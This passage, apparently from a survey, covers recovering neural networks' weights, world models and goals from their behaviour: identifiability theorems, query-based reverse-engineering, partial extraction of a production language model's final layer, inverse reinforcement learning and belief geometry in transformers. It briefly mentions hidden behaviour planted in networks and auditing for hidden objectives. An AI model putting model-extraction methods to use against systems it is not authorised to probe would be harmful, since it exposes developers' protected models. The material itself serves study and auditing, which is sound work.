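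When many units contribute to an output, their kinks and slope changes don't fully determine the function. For example, 6 ReLU(x − 2) and 6 ReLU(2 − x) both have a kink at 2 where the slope rises by 6, but the second slopes on the left and is flat on the right. They differ by the straight line 6(x − 2). In general, the kinks and slope changes of a piecewise linear function determine it up to the addition of one such linear function, a standard theorem that *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) relies on. An observer who also measures the output in one linear piece of the function can determine the whole function, though not always which way each unit faces.

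Kinks can also cancel. The networks ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(5 − x) + 5 both output x for every input. The units switch at 0 in the first network and at 5 in the second, but neither output has a kink. This requires an exact coincidence between weights, which theorems about recovering networks usually exclude by assumption.

### Uniqueness theorems for smooth networks

The earliest general results are about networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Stretching a hidden unit (a unit between input and output) by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes what the network computes, because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z). But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 5 tanh(3x + 1) and −5 tanh(−3x − 1) are the same function. Flipping the signs of a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's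 output unchanged. Reordering the units in a hidden layer also makes no difference, so a layer of three hidden units has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent versions.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that these are the only ambiguities in a tanh network with one hidden layer, provided that no smaller network computes the same function. In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994), Charles Fefferman extended uniqueness to any number of layers and showed that the outputs for all possible inputs also determine how many layers the network has and how many units are in each.

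*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, a shorter account by Fefferman and Markel, sets out the conditions for Fefferman's theorem. No weight or bias (the constant added to a unit's total) may be zero, and no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value. The ratio between two weights leaving the same unit may not be a fraction p/q with q below a certain limit, which is at least 100 times the width of a layer. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet these conditions almost surely. Weights rounded to 8-bit whole numbers on a common scale don't, because the ratio of two such numbers is always a fraction with a denominator of at most 128. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to networks with such weights, though they might still be identifiable. Fefferman and Markel considered their conditions stronger than necessary and hoped someone would find minimal ones.

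The proof treats the network's input t as a complex number. Fefferman and Markel use tanh(z/2) as the activation function, which becomes infinite at every odd multiple of πi. A first-layer unit that computes tanh((wt + θ)/2) therefore becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, (πi − θ)/w, (3πi − θ)/w and so on. The spacing, 2πi/w, gives the size of w, and the position of the points then gives θ. In the second layer, infinitely many such points cluster around each of the first layer's points, and the third layer's points cluster around the second's. The number of levels of clustering gives the depth of the network.

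Nobody could carry this out on a real black box, since it requires perfect knowledge of the output function. The theorem shows that the weights are identifiable but gives no practical way to find them. It also assumes that the nonlinearity is tanh. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, likewise ask whether a network's function determines its weights "with respect to a given nonlinearity". The symmetries that remain depend on that nonlinearity.

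### Reading a ReLU network from its kinks

A practical method exists for ReLU networks. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) uses the fact that such a network is linear except where a unit switches on or off, which puts a visible kink in the output. With two inputs, these switching points form lines across the plane of possible inputs, and the line for a first-layer unit is straight. If that line is x + 2y = 4, the unit's weights and bias must be in the ratio 1 : 2 : −4. Their overall scale can't be recovered because of the scaling symmetry.

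A unit in a later layer produces a line that bends wherever it crosses the line of an earlier unit. Suppose the first layer computes p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(y), and a second-layer unit computes ReLU(2p + q − 3). This unit switches where 2p + q = 3. To the left of x = 0, p is zero and the boundary is the horizontal line y = 3. From x = 0 it descends along y = 3 − 2x until it reaches y = 0 at x = 1.5. Below that, q is zero and the boundary runs straight down.

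The boundary bends at x = 0 and at y = 0, where p and q switch, so the unit must be in a later layer than p and q. The slope of −2 between the bends gives the ratio of its two incoming weights, 2 to 1. Rolnick and Kording proved that the full set of boundaries determines the number of layers, their widths and all the hidden weights, up to reordering and scaling, and that queries can locate the boundaries. The result requires that each unit's boundary is in one piece, that the boundaries of connected units cross, and that neighbouring regions have different linear functions. It also excludes a negligible set of networks with exact coincidences.

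In experiments, the researchers recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. The networks were small, with 10 units in each hidden layer except the one whose size they varied. Some networks were untrained, some had memorised 1,000 arbitrary points, and others had learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. The researchers expect that if all layers have the same width, recovering the first layer takes only slightly more queries than there are weights. The method sometimes failed to identify a small fraction of second-layer weights, and adding noise to the outputs defeats it.

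Some of those missing weights cannot be recovered from queries, because different weights can produce the same function. If a first-layer unit computes p = ReLU(x) and a second-layer unit computes ReLU(p − 3), the result is ReLU(x − 3), which has one kink, at 3. The kink in p at 0 doesn't appear in the output because the second unit is off there. Replacing p with ReLU(x + 1) and the second unit with ReLU(p − 4) gives the same result, but the first unit now switches at −1 instead of 0, and no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. Unlike the cancelling kinks, this ambiguity persists when the weights change slightly.

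Whether a deep ReLU network's weights are identifiable depends on the network. Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out all the symmetries for a class of three-layer networks. They found that a first-layer boundary is fixed as long as some second-layer unit is active somewhere along it, and that boundaries hidden by the second layer can allow further freedom in the weights. They also constructed networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not. Checking each pair of consecutive layers separately therefore can't establish that a deep network is identifiable.

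### Recovering larger networks by imitation

Another approach is to train a second network to imitate the first and then read the second one's weights. Rolnick and Kording reported that this fails completely, even when the imitator has the original's architecture. Martinelli and colleagues got it to work in 2024 by making the imitators larger than the original. If a larger imitator matches the original everywhere, each of its hidden units either duplicates a unit of the original or computes something irrelevant. Their method, Expand-and-Cluster, trains several such imitators, groups the units that recur across them and merges each group into one unit. It recovered networks with up to 256 units in a single hidden layer.

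Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, doubled this to 512 units, or about 407,000 parameters. The original network had learned from the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The imitators were four times as wide and learned from its output scores. The activation function was smooth and chosen to have no symmetries, so this result doesn't extend the ReLU one to a larger network. The errors below are cosine distances between a unit's true and recovered weights, which are 0 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

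| Images used as queries | Number | Average error | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training images | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| With random rotations | 180,000 | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| With one-sided noise | 180,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |

In the first row, the imitators reproduced the original's scores on the digits almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. But their error on pictures of clothing was about 5, and their weights were nowhere near the original's. They had learned to give the same answers on ordinary inputs in a different way. With rotated images, most of the units were recovered correctly, but some were still badly wrong.

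Adding noise to images worked when it made all the pixels brighter or all of them darker, but failed when the noise was centred on zero. Beiser and colleagues attribute this failure to how little zero-centred noise changes the total inside each hidden unit, because the increases and decreases across 784 pixels largely cancel. A query is informative only if it makes the hidden units respond differently, and an investigator who can't see those units has to guess which inputs will do so. When the team had only 5,000 digit images to build queries from, one-sided noise recovered networks of up to 256 hidden units but failed at 512. They succeeded at 512 by also stitching pieces of nine images together to make new ones.

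Cryptographers have also worked on this problem, including a harder version in which the network returns only a label, without scores. Beiser and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues on solving this version in polynomial time. They also cite a paper from later that year in which Ito and colleagues question, in the title, whether the method is really polynomial.

### What a language model's scores reveal

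None of these methods transfers easily to a language model. Finding kinks requires changing the input by tiny amounts, but text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed that way. Attention layers also multiply their inputs together, so a transformer isn't piecewise linear. However, its last step is usually a matrix multiplication, which makes it possible to recover some information about the model.

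The model turns a text into a list h of d numbers, where d is the width of the last layer. It then multiplies h by a matrix W to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand. Every list of 50,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, so the scores can't all vary independently.

With a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, the scores might be h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. A text with h = (1, 2) gets the scores (1, 2, 3, −1), and one with h = (3, 1) gets (3, 1, 4, 2). A third text with h = (5, 0) gets (5, 0, 5, 5), which is twice the second list minus the first. Every further list will be a combination of those two. An observer who has never seen h can therefore find the layer's width by counting how many lists are linearly independent, which here is 2. If the model returns probabilities instead of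 scores, their logarithms equal the scores minus a constant that depends on the text. Subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others removes that constant.

The same lists also reveal W, though only up to a change of coordinates, because replacing W with WT and h with T⁻¹h leaves every score unchanged, as in a linear system. Carlini and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to a commercial system in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The argument recovers only the last matrix. Nearly all of the model's computation goes into producing h, and any other process that produced the same h would give the same scores. In this form, the argument doesn't work if the model returns only text, without scores.

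These results fall far short of recovering a whole language model. Beiser and colleagues' network had one hidden layer and about 407,000 parameters, whereas current language models have many layers and billions of parameters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer who wants to hide behaviour in a network can also make it computationally infeasible to find by queries.

### Known architecture, unknown algorithm

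Each of these recoveries assumes that the investigator already knows roughly what kind of system is being studied. Rolnick and Kording's method finds the number and width of the layers, but it assumes that the system is a fully connected ReLU network. If the system were instead a short program that returns 6x − 12 when x is above 2 and 0 otherwise, the method would report a single ReLU unit with a kink at 2, and no further query would reveal the error. The uniqueness theorems are consistent with the imitations that Block and Anderson constructed, because the theorems exclude such alternatives by assumption. Assuming a general design is often reasonable for an AI system, since developers may publish the design even when they keep the weights secret, but it is much harder to justify for a brain.

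The other limit is that recovering a network's weights does not explain how it works. Beiser and colleagues' best result gives the direction of each hidden unit's weights to within about a twentieth of a degree, but someone would still have to work out how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same problem, even though they have the exact weights.

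## Inferring an agent's world model and goals from its choices

Explaining a system's behaviour may not require its weights. People usually explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and goals. For example, a man carries an umbrella because he expects rain and wants to stay dry. An observer who sees only the umbrella can't infer either, since he might expect sun and want shade. But if he acts sensibly, an observer who knows either what he expects or what he wants can infer the other. Both inferences have mathematical versions, and inferring beliefs from known goals works much better than inferring goals from known beliefs.

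Both versions treat the system as an agent that chooses a series of actions in an environment. The environment is in some state, and each action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. A full list of these transition probabilities is a world model, because anyone who has it can simulate the environment. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, so knowing it means knowing how the agent would behave in every situation.

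### Extracting a world model from choices between goals

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem with the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved something weaker. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem establishes only that a good regulator follows a deterministic policy, and a policy that always takes the same action would qualify.

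Richens and colleagues proved a result closer to the slogan. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees which state it is in. The agent is given a goal, which is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of steps. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, for example, the agent succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent would. They assume nothing about how the agent works or how its developers trained it.

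Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 72% of the time, and an investigator wants to learn this number from the robot's choices. The investigator gives the robot a goal that requires raising one arm and then pushing the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it raised its left arm and the door opens at most k times, or if it raised its right arm and the door opens more than k times. It can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier option, and the arm it raises shows which one it picked.

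| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Arm a perfect robot raises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | right |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | right |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.44 | left |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.18 | left |

The robot switches arms at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. The investigator needs to see only the robot's first movement for each k, so the robot never has to touch the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome fills in the whole world model.

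An imperfect robot may sometimes pick the less likely option. With δ = 0.5 it could raise either arm at k = 7, where the chances are close, but not at k = 6 or k = 8, where the wrong choice would cut its chance of success by more than half. The estimate would then be 0.7 or 0.8. In general, if p is the true probability and N is the number of tries in the goal, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

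For this robot, the bound is 0.20 with 10 pushes and 0.02 with 1,000. An agent that fails often can therefore still yield an accurate model, as long as it keeps its limited competence on very long goals. A goal with N tries has a depth of 2N + 1, because each try takes two steps and raising an arm takes one.

This demands a lot of an agent, because even with ten pushes the two options together cover 1,024 different sequences of openings and failures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the demand by using goals that combine only two sequences. It also extends the theorem to agents that don't always see the full state and to agents that randomise, though the result for randomising agents requires δ to be below one half.

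Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. As the maximum goal depth rose from 10 to 600, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least experienced agents, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the procedure seems to work despite some incompetence. But these agents had been built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can extract a model known to be there, not whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

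### What the extracted model leaves open

The theorem concerns the information an agent contains, and Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't establish how the agent uses its world model, for example whether it plans. Suppose a lookup table like Block's lists the right first action for every goal. An investigator who queried the table about the door would see the same switch at k = 7 and extract the same 0.7, although no entry contains that number. The extraction reveals information that the mechanism must contain in some form, but it doesn't show what that form is or where in the mechanism the information is located.

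The extracted model may also leave out causes. If two features of a state change together, an agent can be optimal for every goal without encoding which one affects the other, just as a network can predict orbits without learning the law that governs them. But *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) recounts a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that agents must have learned an approximate causal model if they keep performing well when someone intervenes on the environment.

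Whether the result counts as the agent's beliefs depends on what the investigator assumes. If the robot acted as though the door opened 90% of the time, it would switch arms at k = 9 and the procedure would return 0.9. That may be the robot's own estimate, even though it is wrong about the door. Richens and colleagues show that their theorem also holds for an agent whose choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, but this version assumes that the agent has a model.

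The extraction fails for short-sighted agents. Suppose the robot only pursues goals it can reach in one step, and it pushes the door instead of kicking it. Pushing might work 90% of the time and kicking 80%, or pushing 20% and kicking 10%, or both might work equally often. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals no limit on any single transition probability, because it only compares one action with another. Longer goals help because they make the agent compare how often the door opens with a number the investigator chose.

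An agent with a single long-term goal falls somewhere in between, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much partial information its policy contains. In a maze with one exit, an agent that only has to get out needn't distinguish between two squares that are equally far from the exit. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* to explain why agents need a variety of goals before anyone can extract a unique world model. Their method reads the scores that an agent assigns to its possible actions, so it needs more than black-box access. They extracted an accurate model, with only four goals, from an agent trained to move a simulated arm to target positions. The model was good enough to plan for target velocities, which the agent had never been trained to reach.

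### Many rewards for the same behaviour

An investigator who knows the environment and the agent's policy can try to infer the agent's goal. A goal is usually represented as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem of inferring R from a policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

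The set of reward functions that make an agent's policy optimal is always large. It includes the function that gives zero reward for everything, because every policy then does equally well. Doubling every reward or adding the same constant to the reward at each step also leaves the best policy unchanged, but these changes are harmless because they don't alter what the agent prefers.

Other alternative reward functions look like quite different goals. For example, we can assign each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Moving from s₀ to s₁ then adds γΦ(s₁), and leaving s₁ at the next step subtracts Φ(s₁), which is discounted to γΦ(s₁) because it comes one step later. These terms cancel, as do all the later pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every plan. The agent therefore behaves exactly as before, even though the new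 reward function might suggest that it strongly prefers certain states.

Chance can also make an agent's goals ambiguous. Suppose an agent can buy lottery tickets that win half the time. One reward function gives 10 for a winning ticket and nothing for a losing one, and another gives 5 for any ticket. Both average 5 per ticket, so an agent maximising its expected reward would make the same choices under either. We can't tell from those choices whether it likes winning or just likes buying tickets.

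### A maximiser, a minimiser and a habit

So far the investigator has assumed that the agent pursues its reward well. People often don't, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The investigator sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer from it both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

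Consider an agent with two buttons that always presses the left one. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description | Reward for left | Reward for right | Rule for choosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect maximiser of R | 1 | 0 | take the higher |
| Perfect minimiser of −R | −1 | 0 | take the lower |
| Fixed habit | anything | anything | press left |

Someone who wanted to help this agent should press left if it is a maximiser and right if it is a minimiser, and needn't press either if it is acting from habit. But the agent would press left every time in all three cases, so watching it for longer won't show which one is true.

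The same construction works for any policy. Let R be 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The person can then be described equally well as perfectly maximising R, perfectly minimising −R, or acting from habit with no relevant wants. Observing them in new environments doesn't help, because the construction covers those situations too. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point by supposing that the investigator already knows the person's entire policy.

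Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this preference doesn't help. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so a pair that fits can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three artificial descriptions come close to this minimum because a short program can build each of them from the policy. If some realistic pair (p, R) is correct, reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair that fits equally well and is about as simple, but attributes the opposite desires to the person.

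They also argue that the realistic description is more complex than the artificial ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A realistic description has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support this conjecture with such examples but do not prove it.

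The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give the correct description the shortest code. Descriptions that are "about as simple" as each other can also still differ in length. If each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. But whether the maximiser or the minimiser has the longer description depends on the language, and the choice of language is not evidence about what the person wants.

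Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and an investigator could use the same assumptions.

### How far assumptions about rationality narrow the set

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliable they are. This rules out an agent that tries to minimise value. It also makes mistakes informative. If a perfect maximiser always picks an apple over a banana or a cherry, its choices don't show how it ranks the other two. A noisily rational agent might pick the apple 70% of the time, the banana 20% and the cherry 10%. If β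 is 1, the apple is worth ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25 more than the banana, and the banana ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69 more than the cherry. If β is 2, both differences halve but the ranking stays the same.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions an agent's behaviour cannot distinguish. If the agent is noisily rational with a known β, these functions differ only by the two changes described above: adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and redistributing reward between chance outcomes without changing the average. Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies in that environment, so the investigator learns the full ranking. If the agent is perfectly optimal and shows every optimal action, the investigator learns which policies are best, but generally not how the others compare.

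This strong result holds only in the environment where the investigator watched the agent. Suppose tickets start winning 90% of the time. The agent that likes winning now gets 9 per ticket on average, while the agent that likes buying still gets 5. Even tiny changes can matter. A reward of 1,005 for winning and −995 for losing also averages 5 at even odds, but 25 if the chance of winning rises to 51%. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the remaining candidates can be as far apart as two reward functions can be. Nearly the same holds for the discount factor, because the γΦ(s′) and Φ(s) terms no longer cancel if γ changes, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. This matters to auditors who look for hidden objectives in AI systems, because they want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't tested.

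The same examples show why observing several environments helps. Suppose the agent can have a sure 6 instead of a ticket. If the ticket has even odds of winning, the agent will take the 6 under either reward function. If the ticket has a 90% chance of winning, the agent will buy it only if it likes winning. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, for an optimal agent, observing enough different environments leaves only the harmless ambiguity about scale and constants, but they deny that this works when the agent's rationality is unknown.

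How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve its recommendations. Any reward function that ranks the routes correctly is enough for that purpose. Economists often also want to predict how people would respond to a change in policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and one team used Danes' choices under the high tax to infer their preferences and predict what they would do under much lower rates. Such a prediction relies on the model of how people choose and can't be fully checked against past behaviour.

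Some errors in that model do more damage than others. Skalse and Abate show that an investigator who assumes noisy rationality will still correctly infer which policies are best if the agent takes every action some of the time but takes the best one most often. A smoker who wants to quit but usually lights up doesn't meet this condition, so the investigator would infer that they want to smoke. Assuming perfect optimality is riskier, because no departure from it is guaranteed to be harmless. Using the wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed to be harmless either. This matters in practice because most methods assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step, and a large body of behavioural research suggests that they don't.

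A weaker assumption is that each person falls short of the best possible performance by no more than a stated amount. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) turn each person's limit into a constraint on the reward function and keep only the reward functions that satisfy them all. Adding people can only shrink this set, and it can narrow towards the right answer even if nobody performs close to optimally, as long as their behaviour covers enough possible situations. But someone still has to supply the limits, which Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies can't be inferred from the behaviour alone.

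## Predicting internal structure from the training data

An investigator who knows exactly what text a network learned to predict can work out what a good predictor of that text would need to track, and then look for it inside the network. Several teams have done this with artificial data, because they could design its source and calculate in advance what to look for.

### The beliefs of an ideal predictor

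A hidden Markov process produces a series of symbols while moving at random between states that an observer never sees. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Mess3, which has three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, and then emits a symbol. State 1 emits A, state 2 emits B and state 3 emits C with probability 0.85, and each state emits each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

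An optimal observer keeps a probability for each of the three states and updates them after every symbol. Suppose the observer starts with one third for each and sees an A. A has probability 0.85 in state 1 and 0.075 in each of the others, so the new probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next symbol is a B, the observer adjusts these for a possible move between states, multiplies each by the chance of a B in that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

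| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief after A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Times the chance of a B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Divided by the total, 0.1632 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The figure 0.7725, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 0.075. In general, if η is the row of three probabilities and x is the new symbol, the updated belief is

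η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where the entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. After many symbols, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a figure containing smaller and smaller copies of itself. Its shape depends only on the process, so the researchers could draw it before training any network.

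They then trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol. Its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, had 64 numbers for each position in the text. For every possible input, the researchers recorded these numbers as a list a and calculated the ideal belief b. They looked for the single matrix W and set of constants c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b across all the inputs. When they plotted Wa + c for every input, the fractal appeared.

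A fitting procedure with 64 numbers might produce almost any figure, so the researchers ran controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also put the other 80% in roughly the right places. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every input to the middle of the triangle. The figure also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the transformer's design alone.

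### What ideal prediction leaves open

Two beliefs about a process's hidden state can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. To test whether a transformer keeps such beliefs apart, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to recover the beliefs' full geometric arrangement, because no single layer contained all of it.

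The argument that a good predictor must keep these distinctions is stronger for recurrent networks, which have to carry forward everything they will need. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, which can go back to the earlier text at every step. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR task perfectly, but whose activations don't contain the beliefs in a linear form. So the data and perfect performance together don't determine how a network stores its beliefs, although training tends to produce the linear form.

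The data don't determine which process produced them. Infinitely many hidden Markov processes generate the same sequences, and the theory predicts beliefs about the states of a minimal one. Linear systems have the same limitation.

A network's design can also change the prediction. The ideal update processes symbols one after another, but attention combines all the earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined a one-layer transformer trained on versions of Mess3 and found a different fractal just after the attention step. They accounted for it by starting from the belief one would have without any evidence and adding a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In one version, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and moves to each other state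 with probability 0.15. A symbol's value as evidence is therefore multiplied by 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 with each step, and the attention paid to earlier symbols fell at about this rate. The later part of the layer turned this fractal into one that closely matched the ideal beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues seem to have worked out the formula after studying the attention, so it is closer to an explanation than a prediction.

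Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested a sharper prediction in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five independent hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so that nothing in the text showed there were five. Tracking each process requires three probabilities, which sum to 1 and so take up two dimensions. A network that tracks the processes separately therefore needs only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. A combined representation would have needed 135 to do the same. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

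The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the ideal beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still started with about 10 dimensions. They later expanded to more when there was a lot of noise, but stayed close to 10 when there was little. Someone who assumed ideal prediction would have got this wrong. Predicting it correctly also requires knowing the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit its data.

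It isn't yet clear how much of this applies to models trained on ordinary text, for which nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Of 13 promising groups, 5 passed at least one test of whether position inside the figure carried predictive information that no single feature did. None of the comparison groups passed. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes having a language model write ordinary prose while researchers nudge its activations in one of eight directions, switching between them according to a hidden Markov chain that the researchers control. The resulting text looks natural but has a known hidden variable.

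Finding a belief in the activations also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not tested whether their transformer contained a circuit for updating beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports separate belief figures in transformers trained on the exchanges of interacting agents, and part of its hypothesis is that these figures play a causal role. Testing for a causal role requires an intervention, such as moving the activations to another point in the triangle and checking whether the predictions change to match.

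### Rules or analogies in GPT-J

Investigators working with real text can instead fit several simple learners to the training data and see which one the language model most resembles. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They studied how GPT-J, an older open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in -able nearly always take -ity (availability), and those ending in -ish take -ness (selfishness). Those ending in -ive or -ous can take either.

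One learner was a rule model, which extracts patterns such as "add -ity after -tive" and applies the most reliable one that fits. The other was an analogy model, which stores all the known pairs and picks the ending whose examples are most similar overall to the new word. The researchers fitted each model both on types, counting each distinct word once, and on tokens, counting every occurrence. They then invented 50 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", for each of the four endings and checked that none occurred in the Pile. They compared the models' choices for these words with GPT-J's, averaged over 12 prompts. The table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-J.

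| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings can't distinguish between the models, but for the variable endings, the token-based analogy model agreed with GPT-J most often. For example, GPT-J chose -ness for the invented word "pepulative". The rule models chose -ity because most words ending in -tive take it. The token-based analogy model chose -ness because similar words include "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for "manipulativity".

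A second test used real words. If GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, a noun's own frequency shouldn't matter. But for every ending, including the most regular, GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly when that noun occurred over 100 times in the Pile than when it occurred at most 10 times. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for these nouns and probably compares them with stored examples instead.

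The results in the table are weaker evidence that GPT-J works by analogy than they first appear. There are two endings to choose from, so random guessing would agree with GPT-J half the time, and 70% agreement leaves a lot unexplained. For -ive, the best analogy model beat the best rule model by about one word in 50, which was not a statistically significant difference. When both models count types, the rule model does better for both variable endings. The evidence that GPT-J is sensitive to how often words occur is stronger than the evidence that it works by analogy.

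The frequency test counts against a pure rule, and against a rule that handles only the regular endings while memory handles the rest. But it doesn't exclude a network that applies a rule to every word and also remembers common words, with both contributing to the final probabilities. Hofmann and colleagues did not look inside GPT-J to see which of these mechanisms it uses.

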